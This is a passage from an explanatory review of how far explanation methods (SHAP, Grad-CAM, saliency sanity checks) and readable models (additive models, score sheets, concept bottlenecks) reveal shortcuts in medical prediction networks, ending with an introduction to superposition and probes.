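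The theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained on real data might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, none of them medical, and tried to tell from the scores whether raising an input raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests may understate how informative heat maps are, because they used individual pixels and people read heat maps by region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that scores for individual inputs fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for whole groups of inputs can succeed where individual scores fail.

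This result means that a Shapley value near zero does not establish that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

Their alternative is a large-scale counterfactual test, which runs the network many times with the input changed in different ways. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could show whether a network reacts to a possible 10-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

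### Scores on hospital records

Results from hospital records look better for attribution. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, using MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records. They trained three networks on each of three tasks, which were predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They removed the inputs that a method scored as important and, separately, those it scored as unimportant. They used the changes in the output to calculate comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which combines the two measures of faithfulness described earlier. They also scored the inputs at random for comparison.

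Integrated gradients and SHAP beat the random scores in all nine combinations of network and task. Chefer, a method for networks with attention layers (layers that weight some parts of the input more than others), could be used in six of the combinations. It beat the random scores in all six and beat integrated gradients in four. The other methods were unreliable. LIME did worse than the random scores in three of the nine combinations, as did DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients. GIM, which its developers designed for language models, did worse than the random scores in two.

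These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because the two tests change the inputs in different ways. Fan and colleagues removed inputs, which is close to what integrated gradients and SHAP measure. Bilodeau and colleagues made small changes around the existing values. In the lactate example, replacing the patient's value of 4 with the baseline value of 1 lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in all three models, which matches the score of 0.2.

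In the earlier example of "fever" and "rigors", the combined measure gives zero to an explanation that picks only "fever", even though that word was sufficient. A high score shows only that the network used the inputs the explanation picked, and those inputs could still be a leak or a shortcut.

Explanations can also take a long time to compute. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the death-prediction task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. The Chefer method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

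### Whether a heat map depends on the network

Grad-CAM is among the most widely used heat-map methods for medical images. It works on the last layers of an image network, which no longer hold the full picture. When DenseNet-121, a common image network, receives an X-ray 320 pixels wide, its last layers hold a grid of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell contains 1,024 numbers, one for each visual pattern that the network learned to detect. Grad-CAM makes a map in three steps:

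1. For each pattern, calculate how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger, averaged over the grid.
2. Multiply the pattern's values across the grid by that average, and add up the results for all the patterns.
3. Set negative cells to zero and stretch the grid over the X-ray.

Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can show a region but not a fine outline.

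If a map describes what a network learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it moves back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network.

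Randomising the network's top layers scrambled which pixels integrated gradients marked as counting for and against the answer, but the shape of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible in the map. A person looking at it could easily have thought that the network still recognised birds.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the 2018 checks depends on the test images. Its tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights, so it passed. A method that fails the 2018 checks may therefore still be useful on some tasks. Passing them is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about what the network uses.

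### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heat maps from seven methods highlight the same areas that radiologists mark for ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its maps overlapped the outlines 27% less on average than the second group's markings did. The hottest point of its map fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was largest for small or irregular findings.

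The network could detect a finding accurately and still produce a poor heat map. For tubes and other support devices, it had an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map was on the device only 36% of the time. On two findings, however, Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines better than the second group of radiologists did.

A heat map can partly overlap the diseased area without using the patient's image, because each illness tends to appear in the same part of the chest. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) averaged the outlines of collapsed lungs from earlier patients and used that average as the heat map for every new patient. The average located collapsed lungs as well as Grad-CAM did, and better than plain or integrated gradients.

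Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, made a stricter comparison by drawing a box around the hot area of each map and moving the box elsewhere without changing its size. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in the NIH collection, and on two of eight in the collection that Saporta's team had outlined. Three radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven findings, so the test can be passed.

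Some maps do match the outlines well. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour outline in 91% of cases across 912 images. But agreement with an outline measures how plausible the map looks. If a network relies on a scanner mark, a faithful map should highlight the mark and miss the tumour. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match may come from either the network or the heat-map method.

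Qiu's results show that a heat map can agree more closely with radiologists and yet be less faithful to the network. Qiu combined a conventional heat map with a second map that showed how unusual each part of the X-ray was compared with other patients. The combination matched the radiologists' boxes better than the two conventional methods did, but it was the least faithful of the three when Qiu covered parts of the X-ray and measured how the network's output changed.

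### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested heat maps on networks with known faults. The datasets were knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays for estimating a child's bone age. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

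On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps from a faulty network, which relied on the tag, resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Their similarity to it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score near 0. But the maps from a sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

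A tester who doesn't know about the tag might look only at X-rays without it. On those X-rays, the similarity between the faulty network's maps and the sound network's maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. By their own scale, however, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps. In practice, a hospital has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with, and a map of an X-ray without the tag can't highlight the tag.

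The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend various dog-breed networks. The median rating for a faulty network was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps, even when the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps lowered people's confidence but did not lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and also saw results from a tool that tests how a network responds to a named concept.

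*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Its approach also relies on comparing explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. It can therefore help researchers rank methods, but a hospital would still lack a copy of its network without the shortcut.

### Heat maps as a warning at a new hospital

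Even an incomplete explanation would be useful if it warned doctors about wrong predictions. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this with DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, two networks trained on NIH X-rays. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into squares and uses attention layers to relate them to each other. The researchers ran both networks on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of three or five radiologists had agreed on the others. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per X-ray.

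When a network reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and the hospital. Chapagai and colleagues wanted to know whether the heat maps could separate the wrong reports from the correct ones. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}.$$

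If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, $E$ is 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives 1.

They compared $E$ with the network's own confidence, which is how far its output was above the threshold for reporting a finding. The middle columns below give the chance that a correct report from DenseNet-121 scored higher than a wrong one; guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, they used NIH patients to fit a warning formula based on confidence and on whether the network gave similar outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. They then measured how much adding $E$ changed the formula's performance.

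| Hospital | Heat map ($E$) | Confidence | Change from adding $E$ to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For ViT-B/16, $E$ was between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site, and adding it improved the formula by at most 0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the researchers could rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

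In Hanoi, the heat maps from DenseNet-121 contained some information about which reports were wrong, but using them made the formula worse. At NIH, reports with heat concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong than others with the same confidence, so the formula gave $E$ a negative weight. In Hanoi, such reports were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP changed in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues think it came largely from a different mix of findings, because $E$ predicted errors about as well as chance at both sites when they looked at one finding at a time. Refitting the formula with labels from Hanoi gave $E$ a positive weight but did not clearly improve the detection of wrong reports.

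Confidence was a modest guide to which reports were wrong, but a more useful one than $E$. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's reports were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered the error rate to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ lowered it to 50%.

The mathematics of Grad-CAM helps explain the result. In DenseNet-121, the map's values, before negative ones are set to zero, add up to a fixed multiple of the network's score for the finding, plus a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the X-ray and is not an independent check on it. When the network is confidently wrong, something in the chest has usually produced the high score, and the map highlights it just as it would for a correct report.

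Both networks passed the weight-randomisation check, so passing it guarantees little. The study's measure, $E$, is crude, since heat on the wrong lung counts as much as heat on the tumour. Chapagai and colleagues note that another measure, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might work better. No radiologists looked at the maps, and some of the reports counted as wrong at NIH may have been correct, because labels taken from written reports contain errors.

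When the researchers refitted the formula with local labels, $E$ helped detect findings the networks had missed, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and outside site. They had not planned this analysis, and they think hospitals should first use local labels to adjust the thresholds. At the thresholds set on NIH data, DenseNet-121 found 42% of pulmonary oedema cases at NIH and less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well.

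### From a heat map to a test

The best argument for attribution methods is that they have found real faults. Heat maps highlighted text markers in the COVID-19 networks, and SHAP exposed the discharge phrases in surgical notes. Even a method that is often wrong can be worth using to look for faults, because a false lead only means running another experiment. In the invented network, a tester who saw the mark's score of 0.71 would add the mark to an X-ray with clear lungs. The output would jump from 0 to 1, which would confirm the fault even if the score had been 0.6.

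A reassuring heat map is much weaker evidence. Heat over a collapsed lung may come from the chest drain lying across it. The network may also rely on image sharpness, which has no location to highlight, or on the hospital's identity, which most regions of an X-ray can reveal. Some developers now include such warnings with their own maps. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* cautions that heat in a plausible place may come from normal anatomy or an image artefact that happens to occur with the diagnosis.

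A heat map cannot prove that a network ignores a scanner mark. To support that claim, a tester would have to add and remove the mark on many patients' X-rays and show that the predictions stay the same.

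## Models built to be readable: score sheets, additive models and concept layers

A transparent model is simple enough for a person to read its whole calculation. A tester can check whether it uses a scanner mark by reading the formula, without heat maps or altered X-rays. But someone who reads the whole formula may still not recognise what is wrong with it, and developers may have to give up accuracy to get a formula that anyone can read.

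### Asthma and the pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project did not use the neural networks.

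The project also tested a program that learns readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where effective treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. But hospitals would use the new model to decide whom to admit, so if it rated asthma patients as low-risk, hospitals would send them home without the care that had kept them alive.

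The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received faster treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

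Caruana and colleagues do not describe testing whether the networks had learned the asthma pattern. They could have checked by switching the asthma input on and off, but they were worried about patterns nobody suspected. Tests at other hospitals might not have exposed such patterns either, as with the chest drains. In a lecture, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

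### One curve for each variable

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues took one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and fitted an additive model. This kind of model calculates the log odds of death by adding up separate terms:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in K}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk and $\beta_0$ is a baseline shared by everyone. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing the contribution of one variable at each of its values. Each $f_{ij}$ is a grid showing the extra contribution of a pair of variables, and $K$ is the list of chosen pairs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The fitting program builds the curves first, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists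 of a baseline and 56 graphs.

For an invented patient, the calculation might look like this:

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 72 | +0.1 |
| 36 breaths a minute | +0.5 |
| Normal blood urea | −0.2 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.3 |

Log odds of −2.3 correspond to a risk of 9%. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.8, which is a risk of 14%.

The real model had the same fault, which was visible in its asthma graph. Other graphs showed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients get treatment sooner. Predicted risk was also lower when nobody had measured a patient's blood urea, which suggests that doctors skip the test when a patient looks well. The model was therefore partly using the doctor's impression, like the sepsis network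 that relied on blood cultures. The heart-rate graph barely changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found no values in that range in the records. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as 0.

Reading the curves can also settle whether a model obeys a rule on every input, which testing on patients can hardly do. To check that risk never falls with age, a reader looks for any drop in the age curve and checks the grids that include age. In the pneumonia model, the curve drops after age 100. Caruana and colleagues think this is probably a chance result of having so few patients that old.

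Reading every term becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The same researchers built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor could look at only the largest terms for each patient. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, which added 0.30 to the log odds. The model makes its prediction by adding these numbers, so nobody needs to test whether they are faithful, as they would with scores from an attribution method. But the six largest terms are only a small part of the calculation.

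### Whether deleting a term repairs the model

*GAM Changer* (2021) describes a program that lets a doctor delete the asthma bar in the pneumonia model, changing its score from −0.2 to 0. It calls this a conservative repair, because the model then gives asthma patients an average risk. Caruana and colleagues point out that their risk without intensive care is probably well above average, but how far above can't be estimated from the records, because hospitals rarely withheld that care. A doctor could set a positive score by hand, but would have to judge its size without data.

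Variables that occur together cause another problem. Take 10,000 invented patients with pneumonia:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Asthma, no wheezing | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Wheezing, no asthma | 900 | 108 | 12% |
| Neither | 8,100 | 972 | 12% |

In this group, wheezing makes no difference to the death rate once we know whether the patient has asthma. But if a developer removes asthma from the data and retrains the model, the new model will treat wheezing as protective, because 148 of the 1,700 patients who wheeze died (8.7%), compared with 982 of the 8,300 who do not (11.8%). Removing asthma therefore shifts the error to another variable, and the model now also understates the risk of 900 patients who never had asthma.

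Deleting the asthma term from the finished model, without retraining, avoids this. The program fitted the wheezing curve with the asthma variable present, so the curve is flat and stays flat. In real records, however, doctors may fail to record some patients' asthma. The wheezing curve will then pick up part of the effect, and deleting the asthma term will leave that part in place. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations, and that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change some of the other variables' graphs.

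*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a physician and several researchers editing the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma and adjusted the age curve, and the program showed them which other variables were correlated with the one they were changing. This helps users find variables that may still carry the effect, but they still have to decide which of those correlations are harmful.

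The repair also makes the model less accurate on past patients. In the invented group, the edited model gives asthma patients a risk of about 12%, but only 5% of them died. A developer who judged the two versions by this accuracy would choose the dangerous, unedited version.

### Score sheets

A score sheet replaces the curves with whole numbers of points, which a doctor can add up without a computer. Rudin notes that physicians have developed hundreds of them. A common shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but she says this tends to produce inaccurate scores. RiskSLIM, a method from her group, searches directly for the best whole numbers by minimising

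$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of non-zero }b_j).$$

Here $b_j$ is the number of points for item $j$, a whole number from −10 to 10, $x_{ij}$ is patient $i$'s value for that item, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part measures the error on $n$ patients. The second penalizes longer score sheets, so the program adds an item only if it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$. Finding the best whole numbers is much harder than fitting ordinary weights, because a program can't reach them by small adjustments.

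RiskSLIM chooses among items that someone has already defined. In 2026, two groups used language models to propose the items as well. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, describe AgentScore, which builds checklists worth one point per item:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and summary statistics, but no individual patient records, and proposes rules.
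2. Ordinary software tests each rule on patient data. It rejects rules that barely predict the outcome and rules that mostly pick out the same patients as an earlier one.
3. Another language model rejects rules that make no clinical sense.
4. A third proposes short checklists from the remaining rules, and the software keeps the one that performs best on patients set aside for this purpose.

One of its checklists identifies people with cystic fibrosis who are at high risk of dying. FEV1 is the amount of air a person can force out in one second, given here as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person.

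| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV1 at least 15% below the best of the past five years | 1 |
| FEV1 of 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV1 of 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |
| High risk | 2 or more |

Anyone can see how the checklist works. A patient with an FEV1 of 28% scores on both the second and third items, which is enough to be classed as high risk whatever the other answers. The checklist therefore includes a rule doctors already use, that an FEV1 below 30% means high risk, and adds other ways to reach the threshold. It was developed on British patients and ranked Canadian patients by risk better than that rule did.

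The tests on data were essential to AgentScore's accuracy. Across eight prediction tasks from American hospital records, it had a mean AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a language model that wrote checklists without the tests. But a rule can pass the tests and still be unsafe. A rule that gives a point for not having asthma could pass them on the pneumonia records, because patients with asthma in those records did die less often. Only the review by another language model might reject it.

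In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), by Xu, Yang and colleagues, the language model writes the whole prediction model as a short computer program, such as a series of if-then rules. It then makes small changes based on the patients the program got wrong. The system keeps every version that is valid code, even if it is less accurate than the last, and chooses the one that performs best on separate patients.

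Xu and colleagues report that the method did especially well with very little data. Trained on 10 patients, it had an F1 score of 0.62 for depression and 0.69 on a set of critical-care patients. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. CORELS, another program that learns rules, scored 0.41 and 0.52. But half of the test patients had the condition, so a program that called everyone ill would score 0.67. In a comparison of language models, the best depression program scored 0.66. Like the other programs, it is easy to read, but it is close to useless because it correctly cleared only 19% of the patients without depression, though it found 90% of those with it.

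### Concept bottlenecks for images

An X-ray has no variables to list on a score sheet, and a curve for one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. A concept bottleneck is a network that must predict named clinical findings first and base its answer on them. It works in two steps:

1. An image network examines the X-ray and gives a probability for each finding on a fixed list, such as an enlarged heart.
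2. A simpler model calculates the diagnosis from those probabilities, without access to the image.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built one with 11 findings and six possible labels. A radiologist decided which findings each disease can cause. The second step then estimates how likely each disease is to produce each finding:

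$$P(\text{finding }k)=1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j}(1-\eta_{jk}).$$

The product covers the diseases the patient has. $\eta_{jk}$ is the chance that disease $j$ produces finding $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. If the radiologist ruled out a link, $\eta_{jk}$ is fixed at zero, so training can't create the link. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings.

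Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, pneumonia produces consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) with a chance of 0.7, and other causes produce it with a chance of 0.05. Consolidation then appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 71.5% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others. If the network detects consolidation with certainty and the model considers nothing else, the risk of pneumonia is

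$$\frac{0.1\times0.715}{0.1\times0.715+0.9\times0.05}\approx61\%.$$

If a doctor looks at the X-ray and sees no consolidation, she can correct the network's mistake without knowing anything about its weights, by changing that finding to "absent". The same calculation then gives a risk of 3%.

The benefit of such corrections varies widely. When researchers replaced every wrong finding with the correct one in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), the AUROC for the diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but only by 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. Even these gains assume that someone already knows which findings are wrong, whereas in practice a doctor would have to find them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that the benefit also depends on which findings people are asked to check. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*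 (2025) finds that corrections do not consistently improve results on images unlike the training data, where doctors would need them most.

Developers can also use corrections to look for faults. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) changed findings one by one in models for Mayo Clinic ultrasound images and for chest X-rays, to separate findings that should affect the diagnosis from those only correlated with it. They checked the results with medical experts and retrained the models on altered examples. The retrained models were as accurate as before, and occasionally more accurate.

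### Leakage through the findings

The second step is supposed to use only the findings, but the probabilities can carry other information. This is called leakage. Suppose pneumonia is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B, and a network gives these probabilities of consolidation:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation present | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Consolidation absent | 0.25 | 0.05 |

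With a threshold of 0.5, the network classifies consolidation correctly every time. But each number also identifies the hospital, and a flexible second step can use that information to predict pneumonia. A doctor would see a plausible finding and a diagnosis that seems to follow from it. If developers train both steps together to predict the diagnosis, training can favour numbers like these because they lower the error.

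*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $Y$ is the diagnosis, $C_i$ is the true finding and $\hat C_i$ is the network's version of it. The network's version should not reveal more about the diagnosis than the finding itself does. One finding's number can also carry information about other findings, and some designs deliberately let extra information bypass the findings altogether.

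*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns the definition into a test. It starts with the findings least related to the diagnosis and trains two simple classifiers to predict the diagnosis, one from the true findings and one from the network's. If the second classifier does better, the network's findings leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on information theory, but tests it mainly on artificial data.

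The simplest remedy is to round every finding to yes or no before the second step, which makes Hospitals A and B indistinguishable in the table above. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc restriction. A network could still pass on some information through a pattern of wrong answers, and rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, such as a 55% chance of consolidation. If the list of findings lacks something the diagnosis depends on, a model without leakage will be less accurate. Designs that give each finding a longer code can recover the accuracy, but they tend to leak more. Leakage makes corrections less reliable, because a doctor who overwrites a finding also erases any other information its number carried.

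In one ultrasound model, it is hard to tell how much of the diagnosis depends on the findings. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports that setting every finding with a score above 0.1 to zero lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.70. The drop shows that the diagnosis depends on the findings, but 0.70 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Either the very low scores still carried useful information, or some information reached the diagnosis without passing through the finding scores.

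Even without leakage, a concept bottleneck makes only its second step readable. The first step is an ordinary image network, which may detect a collapsed lung from a chest drain or consolidation from a hospital's text marker. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcuts in the pneumonia study by Zech's team, but a concept bottleneck might simply have listed "consolidation". *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to address this by tying each finding to a place in the image where a person can check for it. This check would expose a network that detects consolidation from a text marker, but not one that relies on the sharpness of the lung area.

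### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains an image by comparing it with examples. Rudin describes a design by Chen, Li and colleagues, who tested it on photographs of birds:

1. During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each species, such as the head of one sparrow and the throat of another.
2. For a new photograph, it measures how closely any part of the image resembles each prototype.
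3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The network uses the similarities to calculate its prediction, so the explanation is part of the calculation rather than a separate guess about it. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, and people can't read that part. If it matched a patient's lung to a prototype of pneumonia, a radiologist might assume it had compared the shadows when it had compared the image contrast produced by the two scanners. A tester could check this by changing the contrast and measuring the similarity again.

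### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She makes this claim most strongly for tabular data with meaningful variables, where she says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

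Rudin's explanation is that a limited dataset allows many different models to fit almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given problem. Equally accurate models may also rely on different variables, which Rudin sees as an advantage because an expert can choose the one that makes most sense. She adds that people who can read a model find and correct mistakes in the data, which can raise accuracy. The missing heart rates in the pneumonia records are one such mistake.

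The table compares readable models with less readable ones trained on the same data.

| Task | Readable model | AUROC | Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Additive model with pairs | 0.783 | LogitBoost | 0.784 |
| Six chest X-ray labels | Concept bottleneck | 0.797 | InceptionV3 image network | 0.683 |

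For tables of patient data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. LogitBoost combines many small models into one that is hard to read, and it had no real advantage in the two comparisons by Caruana and colleagues. They did not retrain a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients. That margin would put the networks at about 0.86, level with the additive model. On the project's other dataset, the gap between the networks and logistic regression was 0.09, so the choice of readable model matters a great deal.

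Very short models can lose more predictive performance. AgentScore's mean of 0.71 was close to the 0.72 of logistic regression and the 0.73 of a decision tree. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues did not compare it with a neural network, and they do not expect checklists to outperform black boxes consistently. Xu and colleagues included three kinds of neural network in their comparison. With up to 3,000 training patients, some of the networks and statistical models overtook the readable programs.

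The X-ray result is weak evidence, though it looks even better for readable models. Rafferty and colleagues compared their bottleneck model with a single unrestricted network, whose AUROC of 0.683 is low. Rudin complains that researchers often put too little effort into tuning their comparison models, and that could have happened here. The bottleneck model also learned from extra labels for the 11 findings. Software had extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same radiology reports, and some findings nearly repeat a diagnosis, such as "infection" for pneumonia.

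A fairer comparison in the same study kept the image network the same and changed only the second step. The AUROC was 0.797 with the radiologist's links between diseases and findings, and 0.763 when the model could learn any links. Medical knowledge therefore improved accuracy among readable models, but we cannot infer from this how they compare with the best unrestricted network. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports accuracy similar to that of other bottleneck models, which leaves the same question open.

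There is less evidence on readable models for clinical text and for waveforms such as heart tracings. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw data such as images and sound, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on free text. A readable model of a heart tracing needs named measurements, such as the time between beats. If a network predicts well from a feature that no cardiologist has named, a readable model can't use that feature until someone identifies it.

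## Reading the network's internal representations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers a network computes between its input and its output to look for unnamed features and unsuspected shortcuts.

### Why one node rarely has one meaning

Checking which inputs activate each node, one node at a time, usually fails to show what a network represents because it represents more concepts than it has nodes. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain that a language model spreads a concept such as "heart failure" over many nodes and uses each node for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

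Take an invented layer with two nodes that represents three things on a chest X-ray:

| On the X-ray | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 1 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | 0 | 1 |
| ECG lead (a heart monitor's wire) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first node activates for both drains and ECG leads. Someone who looked only at X-rays with drains would label it "drain", and that label would be wrong when the node activated for ECG leads. Later layers can still tell the three features apart by using both nodes, as long as the features seldom appear together.

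Researchers have made this mistake with real nodes. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary critical of the field, describes a study of the language network BERT. The sentences that most activated one node shared a clear pattern, but in a second collection of sentences the node responded to something else.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a network's internal activity to test what information is present there. To test for chest drains, a researcher runs the network on X-rays with and without drains, records the activity $h$ of one layer for each X-ray, and fits a logistic regression:

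$$P(\text{drain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

This training changes only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, not the network. If the probe then recognises drains on new X-rays, the layer contains information about drains.

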